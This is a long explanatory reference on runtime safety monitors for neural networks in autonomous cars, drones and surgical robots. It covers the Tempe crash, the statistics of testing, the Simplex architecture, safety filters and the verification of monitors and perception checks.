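# Runtime safety monitors for neural networks in self-driving cars, landing drones and surgical robots

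## Why is testing before release not enough for a safety-critical neural network?

A runtime safety monitor checks a neural network, or the system using it, while a machine is operating, and triggers a corrective action when the network appears to be wrong. Engineers design these monitors for self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone within seconds.

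A neural network's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from hand-written code. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. A *perception network* turns sensor data, such as camera images, into an estimate of the machine's surroundings, often by labelling every pixel (road, tree, person). A *learned controller* chooses movements, such as a steering angle or the path of a gripper. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that only deep networks can pick out pedestrians in colour images of uncontrolled surroundings, and that a car or a landing drone cannot be safe without that information.

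Developers test and analyse these systems before release, in a stage called *offline validation*. This stage has to rule out failures like those below.

### Three failures

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept switching its label for her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software treated her as standing still or moving along the neighbouring lane and did not correctly predict her path. It placed her squarely in front of the car only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to then delay braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The human operator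 was supposed to step in, but she got no alert when that second began and had been looking down towards her phone. The car was still doing 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip.

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) reports the drone failure, which occurred in a desk experiment. The paper considers a 7 kg drone that carries equipment such as defibrillators over a city at a height of about 120 metres. If the drone can no longer navigate, it has to choose a landing place from its own camera images. An accident involving road vehicles gets the worst severity rating, 5, while injuring people on the ground gets a 4. A parachute softens the blow to a pedestrian but does not protect drivers when a drone comes down in traffic. The perception network coped reasonably well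 with an image from its own test set. On a sunset image from a different height, it clearly failed and missed stretches of road, which the landing software could then have treated as safe ground. A monitor flagged much of the missed road, but many areas containing road still got past it. The demonstration used two images and did not measure an error rate.

The closest case for surgery also comes from the laboratory. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a dVRK, a surgical robot used for research, tried to pull pieces of tissue into a goal shape. The tissue was not in a living body, and some of it was of types unlike those in the training data. Some attempts succeeded, some succeeded after the robot asked for human help, and some failed. In a patient, a controller that wrongly predicts how tissue deforms under the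 gripper could tear it.

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, covers TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where to go but moves nothing itself. In its first three years or so on the market, US regulators received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the maker added AI, they received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. The reports are unconfirmed, and a device that sells better will collect more of them with or without AI, so they justify closer investigation but are weak evidence that AI made the system less safe.

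Safety engineers give the words *fault*, *failure* and *hazard* narrow meanings. A *fault* is an underlying defect or abnormal condition, such as the rule that erased the tracking history in Tempe. A *failure* occurs when a component stops delivering the right result, as with the wrong path prediction in that crash. A *hazard* is a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, which in Tempe was a car heading for a person at 43 mph with no plan to stop.

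A hazard can also arise without any failure. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its system "immediately detected" the child and braked hard. If that account is right, no monitor on the perception network would have helped.

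A *false alarm* occurs when a monitor rejects a correct output. Uber's one-second delay was meant to guard against false alarms. The delay was harmful, but Uber's concern was valid because false alarms can also do harm. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) explains that if a drone's monitor rejects a valid landing zone, the aircraft may have no other safe option.

### Four reasons why ordinary software assurance falls short

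Aviation's software standard, DO-178, requires developers to keep a fully traceable record of development and to show that the software performs its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that investigators have never attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under this standard. Ferreira and colleagues give four reasons why this method of assuring software before release does not carry over to neural networks.

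One reason is the lack of a full specification. For example, a mobile robot in a factory must not collide with a human. If the robot has a laser scanner, engineers can turn this requirement into a rule that a computer can check: the braking distance must stay shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for a camera, because it would have to state which arrangements of pixels count as a person. Developers supply labelled examples instead, which leave the boundaries of each category undefined. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, has no category for dogs, so a network that learned from it has no correct label to give when a dog crosses the road.

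A neural network's errors are also hard to trace. When conventional code misbehaves, an engineer can usually find the responsible lines. Uber did so with the tracking rule, and changed the software so that the history is kept when the label changes. A network's wrong label comes from a great many weights acting together, so there is no such line to find. Researchers have proved safety properties of small networks, such as those for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which have about 300 neurons each. But proving such properties is NP-complete in general, which in practice means that the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of a modern perception network.

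Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a network's possible inputs. The same drone researchers later ran their landing network on images of 1,024 by 576 pixels. With 256 brightness levels in each of three colour channels, the number of possible images of that size has about 4.3 million digits. Almost all of those images are noise, but the rest are still far too many to test. Developers narrow the problem by stating an *operational design domain* (ODD), which sets out the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as weather, place and speed. A system can still fail inside its domain, as Uber's car did in Tempe. It was driving on a dry road on a pre-mapped route, within the 45 mph limit, and at night, which Uber allowed.

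Engineers call an input unlike the training data *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and ordinary weather can produce one. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) added artificial fog to 70 drone images and scored each landing place on a hazard scale from 0 to 1. On the clear images, the network's first choice scored an average of 0.502 better than the default action of opening a parachute on the spot. In fog, the margin fell to 0.327.

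The last of the four reasons is that networks can make errors with high confidence. A typical network gives each category a score between 0 and 1, with all the scores adding up to 1, and the machine takes the category with the highest score. Guerin and colleagues warn that the raw score identifies the winning category and little else, so a score of 0.98 should not be read as a 98 per cent chance of being right. A network can therefore be wrong with a near-perfect score, and the machine cannot detect the error from the score alone. Networks also make errors on familiar kinds of input. Ferreira and colleagues put the best image classifiers at close to 91 per cent correct on ImageNet, a standard benchmark whose test images come from the same source as the training images, which leaves roughly one image in eleven wrong.

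### How much failure-free operation would be enough?

The problem with testing the network as a black box is how long it must run before anyone can trust it.

If a system has probability *p* of failing in any one hour, and the hours are independent, its chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. If a test of *n* hours produces no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which the chance of seeing no failures is only 5 per cent. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

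Levy and Perl note that for a function as critical as flight control, aviation accepts a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. Showing this by testing alone takes three billion failure-free hours. Running day and night, one machine would need about 340,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand copies would need about 340 years.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

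That is the best case, and by the same reasoning one fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would require the fleet to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

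The weak point in this argument is the fleet of 100 cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, accepts the arithmetic but questions the limit of 100. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and pass 275 million miles in a little over five months. This is a fair objection for road deaths, and a large manufacturer could gather the evidence. But the evidence would come from cars that customers already drive, after release. Autonomous surgical robots and drones that choose landing places in cities have no comparable fleets.

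The calculation also assumes that the same software drove every mile. Retraining can shift weights throughout a network, so a new version may fail where the old one succeeded. A bigger fleet eases this problem but doesn't remove it. If the owner of those 100,000 cars updates the software every month, each version collects about 52 million miles. A month without a death then shows only that the death rate is below roughly 5.8 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human figure.

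For example, Fortune (2019) reports that Uber made extensive changes after the Tempe crash and told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the pedestrian and triggered braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That may well be true, but it concerns one known event, and the miles driven by the old software are weaker evidence about the new software than they were about the old.

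Test miles driven before a change still provide some evidence of safety if the developer can argue that the change made nothing worse. That argument belongs in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can include test mileage, along with analyses of the hazards and of the mechanisms meant to catch the remaining failures.

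Levy and Perl propose adding a statistical certificate to that evidence. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability, and a tool called RoMA would estimate the network's actual one. RoMA feeds the network many slightly disturbed copies of an input and records the highest score that any wrong category receives. It uses the spread of those scores to estimate how often a disturbance would produce a serious error. On the small ACAS Xu networks, for which exact answers are available, its estimates differed from those answers by less than 1 per cent and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. The method needs no access to the weights, so it also works on large networks. However, it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and this does not always hold. It also tests only disturbances of inputs that the tester already has, so the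 certificate would not cover a dog that nobody thought to include. Levy and Perl also find that no major regulatory framework for AI, including the EU's AI Act, sets the acceptable failure rate that their proposal requires.

### Watching the machine and watching the fleet

Some failures will therefore occur during driving, flight or surgery, and the system needs a way to catch them as they happen. This reference covers two ways to do this, which differ mainly in speed.

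A *safety monitor* runs on the machine and has milliseconds to seconds to act. In Tempe, 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact. When the monitor raises an alarm, a *fallback* takes over, which is an action or a simpler controller, such as braking, a parachute or a handover to the surgeon. *Runtime assurance* is the wider practice of letting an unproven component act only while a trusted monitor and fallback are in place. Ferreira and colleagues stress that a monitor should be simple, because simplicity makes it reliable. They also point out that traditional monitors check the machine's decisions against its estimate of the surroundings, often without checking the estimate itself. If a perception network has labelled a road as grass, a landing there passes the check, so perception networks need their own monitors.

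*In-service monitoring* means collecting and analysing data from machines in use, to find failures and to check the assumptions that developers made before release. It takes days to months, too long to prevent harm in the events being analysed. But it can reveal patterns that data from a single machine could not show, including signs of a defect in the on-board monitor itself.

Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which relies on cameras alone, is an example. Its on-board monitor should detect when glare, dust or similar conditions degrade the cameras, and then warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported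 it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying them consistently.

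## How can a simpler system take control from a neural network in time?

A warning immediately before a crash, like those NHTSA describes in Tesla's cars, leaves no time to act. Engineers therefore first work out which situations the fallback system can recover from and how long it needs, then design the safety monitor to trigger early enough for the fallback to work.

US F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats this rescue as runtime assurance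 with a human in place of the unproven component. The same scheme works with a neural network at the controls, because the monitor checks where the aircraft is heading regardless of who or what is steering.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this type is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose one program sorts lists very fast but nobody can prove it correct, while a slow one, bubble sort, has been proved correct. A small checker stops the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items, gives it a time limit, and goes through its output once to check that the items are in order. If the output fails the check or comes late, bubble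 sort sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha's solution is to let the machine carry out a command of unknown quality after checking only that the simple controller could still stabilise the machine from the resulting state.

A Simplex system has an unproven controller, a fallback simple enough to verify, and a *decision module*, which is the safety monitor in this design. Many times a second, the system goes through the same cycle:

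1. The unproven controller computes a command from the latest sensor data.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the machine would reach by carrying out this command for one cycle.
3. It checks whether the predicted state lies in the *recoverable set*, meaning the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on.
4. If the state is in the set, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the fallback's command replaces it.

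*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives this rule as a formula with two branches. The motors receive the unproven controller's command if the predicted state *x*′ is in the recoverable set *S*, and the fallback's command otherwise.

The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit the wall but cannot brake in time. If the fallback brakes at a rate *b*, a car at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so its state is recoverable only while the wall is at least that far away. At 20 m/s (45 mph) and 4 m/s², that distance is 50 metres. Once stopped, the car stays safe for as long as necessary. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to end in a manoeuvre it can sustain,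 such as circling clear of obstacles.

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The machine starts in the recoverable set, every command that passes the check leaves it there, and the fallback never takes it out. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so a developer can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. Software updates undermine evidence from test miles, and this approach avoids much of that problem. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

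The fallback can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits the secondary one can handle.

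Engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance, or have the monitor simulate the fallback manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends safely, as Auto GCAS does. Computing the set in advance makes the onboard check quick, but it becomes intractable for complicated machines and usually leaves out many recoverable states, so the monitor sometimes steps in sooner than it needs to. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but its forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they run.

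Both methods depend on knowing how the machine responds to commands. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical damage can change this response, so a fallback designed for the intact machine may no longer work. For instance, a burst tyre makes a car's recoverable set smaller than its engineers computed.

### How much time is there?

The combined time to detect the problem, decide, and complete the fallback must be less than the time until the hazard arrives.

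In Tempe, Uber's car had 5.6 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian at 43 mph (19.2 m/s). It was about 108 metres away and needed 46 metres to stop at a steady 4 m/s², so it could have waited 3.2 seconds before braking. Subtracting the 4.8-second braking time from 5.6 seconds leaves only 0.8 seconds for detection and decision, but this limit is stricter than necessary because a braking car takes longer to arrive. When the software detected the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, the car could have stopped short of the pedestrian only by braking immediately at about 8 m/s², a hard emergency stop, and the one-second delay ruled that out.

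The prediction in step 2 also has to look far enough ahead. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how far ahead that was for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering and relied on a Simplex monitor to keep the robot within that limit. In an idealised simulation, looking one cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path in 4,000 runs.

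On the real robot, looking one cycle ahead failed in every configuration, and the worst deviation was over 11 metres. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the robot still crossed the limit three times. Only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept it within the limit throughout, and the largest deviation was then below 0.69 metres. The proof applied to a robot without wheel slip or motor delays, and the longer look-ahead provided a margin for everything the model left out. The researchers found its length by trial, so the formal guarantee does not strictly cover the real robot. They then had a neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving the robot, take control with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs along an urban track, the monitor intervened three times, not counting switches at the start and end of the route, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

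A longer look-ahead makes the monitor intervene earlier, sometimes too early. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

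### Switching or filtering

A *safety filter* changes a dangerous command only as much as safety requires, whereas Simplex replaces it. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula *h* that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast *h* may shrink, and this limit falls to zero as *h* does, so the machine can approach the edge but cannot cross it.

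For the car and the wall, *h* can be the distance that would be left over after a full stop, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *d* is the distance to the wall. A common condition is that *h* may fall no faster than *γh* per second, with the designer choosing *γ*. The distance *d* falls at a rate of *v*, while an acceleration *a* lengthens the braking distance at a rate of *va*/*b*. Putting these together gives a ceiling on acceleration:

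*a* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. If the wall is 100 metres away, the car has 50 metres to spare, and with *γ* = 0.5 the ceiling on its acceleration is 1 m/s². If the network outputs 3 m/s², the filter cuts this to 1 m/s². At the same speed 60 metres from the wall, the car has only 10 metres to spare and the ceiling is −3 m/s², so the filter brakes the car. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than a Simplex monitor, which would still let the network accelerate at that point, since the car could stop in time, and would brake at the full 4 m/s² shortly afterwards.

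Researchers disagree about whether switching or filtering gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues associate *chattering*, a rapid alternation between commands that wears out motors and jolts passengers, with switching, and recommend filters instead. Jäger and colleagues attribute chattering to filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the safety limit on and off repeatedly. Sensor noise may explain the disagreement, because a filter whose output is smooth in theory still relies on a noisy estimate of *h*. Simplex designers can prevent chattering by keeping the fallback in control until the machine is well inside the recoverable set. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

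The stronger objection to filters is that they have to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. For some machines this is quick, but Jäger and colleagues point out that for others it is hard to guarantee that the solver will finish in time or find any safe command at all. Finding a valid *h* for a complicated machine with limited motors is also an unsolved problem. A switch to one well-tested manoeuvre is easier to verify, so it makes sense where a single manoeuvre, such as stopping, is nearly always safe. Filters suit tasks like lane keeping, where a small correction is usually enough and full braking would be hazardous.

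### From a hazard to a rule

Both methods need a formula that separates safe states from unsafe ones. *SMOF: A Safety Monitoring Framework for Autonomous Systems* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure for deriving this formula from a list of hazards.

For example, hazard analysis of a factory robot with an arm on a wheeled base might show that driving fast with the arm stretched out is dangerous. The engineers would turn this into an *invariant*, a condition that must always hold, using only quantities that the monitor can observe. Here, the base must not exceed a set speed while the arm extends beyond it. They would then add a margin. If the limit is 1 m/s and the base could gain 0.2 m/s before the brakes take effect, the monitor has to act at 0.8 m/s.

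Next they list the available interventions and when each one works. The monitor can brake the base at any time, but locking the arm in place helps only if the arm is still folded. A software tool then searches through combinations of interventions and keeps those that make the dangerous state unreachable while still letting the robot reach the states it needs for its work. The second requirement rules out keeping the robot permanently switched off.

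For small drones and other uncrewed aircraft, the standards body ASTM has described how the parts should fit together in a practice called F3269, first published in 2017. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, summarise what it asks of each component:

| Component | What F3269 asks of it |
|---|---|
| Neural network | Other components treat its output as untrusted, even when its inputs are trustworthy |
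| Monitor | Conventional software, certified separately, that indicates at all times whether the network can be trusted |
| Switch | Routes control to the fallback when the monitor finds that the network cannot be trusted |
| Fallback | A trusted component that takes over, possibly with restrictions on what the aircraft can do |

He and Schumann add that the switch must not cause a jolt that could damage the aircraft, and that control must not bounce back and forth between components. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the hope behind the practice, which is that the US aviation regulator would accept the monitors and the architecture once, and developers could then improve the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified.

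### A worked example: the minimum following distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a set of such rules for cars, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following another car assumes the worst on both sides. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car first keeps accelerating for its whole response time, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is the rear car's total travel minus the front car's:

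*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is its minimum braking afterwards, and *c* is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

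- During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s.
- It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.

The minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. A monitor can calculate this in microseconds and trigger braking whenever the gap is smaller.

The minimum distance depends heavily on the assumptions. Adding Uber's one-second delay to the response time raises it from 43 metres to 83. If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the original 43 metres becomes 62. A monitor that still requires 43 metres on that road would let the car follow too closely, even while working as designed.

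A wrong distance from the perception network is worse, because the checker cannot detect it. Suppose the true gap is 35 metres but the network reports 50, 15 too many. The checker compares 50 with the required 43 and passes the state as safe. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds as the rule assumes, the rear car needs 68 metres to stop but has only 35 + 25 = 60 before contact. It hits the stationary car at about 8 m/s, or 18 mph. With the same error, the checker would pass every unsafe gap between 28 and 43 metres, and at 28 metres the impact speed is 11 m/s.

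If engineers knew that the error never exceeded 15 metres, they could raise the minimum to 58 metres and accept more needless braking. But a perception network can also miss a car completely, and no fixed margin protects against that. The system therefore also has to check the perception itself, as the next section explains.

### Experiments with taxiing aircraft

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, tried the F3269 approach on a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. The work used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy project page.

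Three monitors estimate the same distance by other means. One uses satellite positioning (GPS), another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third adds up measured accelerations. A selector uses whichever estimate is currently the most reliable. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and helps decide when the aircraft may resume after an intervention. A contingency manager uses all this information to choose between normal speed, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. It also avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, which are hazardous too.

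To create failures, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the runs that Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. However, Cofer does not report the number of runs, missed errors or needless stops, so the demonstration is evidence that the parts can work together but gives little indication of how often they would fail. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. They can on a runway, where GPS and a painted line provide independent evidence of the aircraft's position, but there is no such evidence of where a pedestrian is.

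*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), from a NASA group, focuses on how to set a monitor's limits for a similar taxiing system. The group used a statistical tool called SYSAI to run the system in a flight simulator. SYSAI varies conditions such as the aircraft's starting position and heading, builds a model of which runs succeed, and selects further runs near the boundary between success and failure. This reduces the number of runs needed, which matters because each takes about three minutes.

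Around half of the runs succeeded when the aircraft could stray up to 40 feet from the centre line, but almost none did when the limit was 30 feet. The network was trained on images taken at 9 am and performed acceptably only from then until about 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark, and by 3 pm the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. Dirt on the lens was harmless in most places but dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel.

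The researchers turned these findings into rules for R2U2, a monitor that checks how signals behave over time. One rule raises an alarm if the heading is more than 10 degrees off for over ten seconds. The delay filters out brief errors but leaves less time to take control. At the researchers' example speed limit of 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course drifts almost 9 metres sideways in ten seconds, over two-thirds of the 40 feet allowed.

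In their 2024 paper, He and Schumann added a second network and used R2U2 to switch between the two. The first network was better overall, but the second was less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches to it when dirt appears in a critical part of the image. If neither network meets the requirements, a conventional fallback takes over. Switching to another network preserves performance, but the evidence that the second one is safe comes from simulated runs, which is much weaker than a proof about a simple fallback. The rules also need checking against the data behind them, because one permits operation until 2:30 pm although the paper reports that performance drops after 2 pm. Neither NASA paper measures how many failures the monitor catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

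### Who verifies the monitor?

A monitor is software too, and a defect in it can remove the protection or cause an accident. Sha lists three properties that developers have to verify: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, the fallback runs on time, and the fallback works correctly despite every fault that the design is meant to tolerate.

Tests alone do not establish that a monitor will always be fast enough. In the delivery-robot experiments, the monitor's check took an average of 0.028 milliseconds over 81,749 cycles, a negligible part of each 50-millisecond cycle. The slowest check took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times the average. That was still fast enough, but Jäger and colleagues do not know why it took so much longer and call for a formal timing analysis.

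It is now practical to prove mathematically that a monitor's code is correct, at least for small monitors. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot. The developer states a condition in a few lines, such as "the average of the last five temperatures is below 18 degrees", and a compiler translates it into C, which runs on small on-board computers. A mistake in the compiler could produce a monitor that crashes or never raises an alarm.

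Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, built a tool called CopilotVerifier to rule this out. It converts both the original condition and the C program into logical formulas. An automatic solver then tries to prove that if the two start a time step in matching states, they raise the same alarms and end the step in matching states. If the proof succeeds, it follows by induction that they agree for as long as the monitor runs. The tool also proves that the C program cannot crash, or that it crashes only where the original would. The team completed the tool in just under a year. CopilotVerifier uncovered several bugs in Copilot, which the Copilot developers have fixed, including memory errors and a function that returned 1 for an input of 0 when it should have returned 0.

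Such a proof shows that the code matches its specification. It is possible because monitor code is short and has a complete specification, which a perception network lacks. Scott and colleagues distinguish such proofs from *validation*, which means checking whether the specification captures what the engineers intended. For example, a proof would not reveal that a following-distance monitor calculates braking distance for a dry road when it is raining.

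The monitor's inputs also need checks. If an F-16's navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions, and the system does not activate when a component it depends on has failed. Typical checks look for a regular signal that a component is still running and for values outside a reasonable range. They catch a failed sensor or an impossible altitude, but they miss the error when a camera system reports a car at 50 metres that is actually at 35, because 50 metres is a reasonable value.

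## How can a monitor tell that a perception network is wrong?

In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out that most runtime checks can read the state they are checking, but a perception monitor has no correct answer to compare the network's output with. It has to rely on indirect signs of error.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort these monitors into three kinds. Their example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

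| Monitor | Condition it tests | What it examines | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | The machine is inside its operational design domain | Position, attitude, weather and similar data | Before the network |
| OOD monitor | The input resembles the training data | The image itself | Before the network |
| OMS monitor | This network is likely to be right on this input | Values inside the network, or its output | During or after the network's calculation |

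An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one on which this particular network gives a wrong answer, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Researchers published many OMS monitors as out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. Dario and colleagues reclassify any method that reads values inside the network as an OMS monitor, because a strange value there can come from a strange image or from the network misreading an ordinary one.

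### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much of the research on monitors measures how well they recognise unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should instead be judged on how well they detect the network's errors. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it handles correctly. A perfect monitor would accept every input in that set and reject all others. Another network trained on the same data would have a different scope and so need a different perfect monitor, but the perfect OOD detector would be the same for both networks.

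They illustrate the difference with a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. When they made the test pictures four times brighter, accuracy fell from 93.7 to 37.9 per cent, so it would be reasonable for an OOD detector to reject such pictures. But the network still correctly labelled one brightened picture as a cat, and rejecting that picture would be a false alarm. The network also labelled an unaltered picture of a frog as a ship. That picture came from the same source as the training data, so a perfect OOD detector would accept it and miss the error.

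It is also unclear where "unfamiliar" begins. The network was still right 80.4 per cent of the time on pictures at twice the normal brightness, and the definition of OOD does not specify whether those pictures count.

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would miss. They simulated the detector in 54 combinations of network and test data, using their knowledge of which source each image came from. The detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed objects for which the network had no category, because the network is always wrong on those. Even then, it missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most combinations. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were distorted versions of familiar ones. The share it misses rises with the proportion of familiar images in the test, because it cannot catch errors on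 those.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors are still useful because they can warn that the machine has entered conditions where there is no evidence that the network works, and they need no examples of the network's errors. But a developer who wants to know whether a monitor makes a machine safer should count how many of the network's errors the monitor catches. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, uses this standard.

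### Checking the operational design domain

An ODD monitor is usually a list of rules. For the landing aircraft, Dario and colleagues use a cone of permitted approaches:

- The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway.
- Its descent path makes an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees with the ground and lies within 4 degrees of the centre line on either side.
- Roll and yaw are within 10 degrees either way, and pitch is between −8 and 0 degrees.

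The monitor takes position from satellite navigation and attitude from inertial sensors, and rejects the image if any value is outside its range. Two nautical miles out, for example, the aircraft must be between about 142 and 246 metres up. The check takes almost no computation and needs no training data, and engineers can verify it like conventional code.

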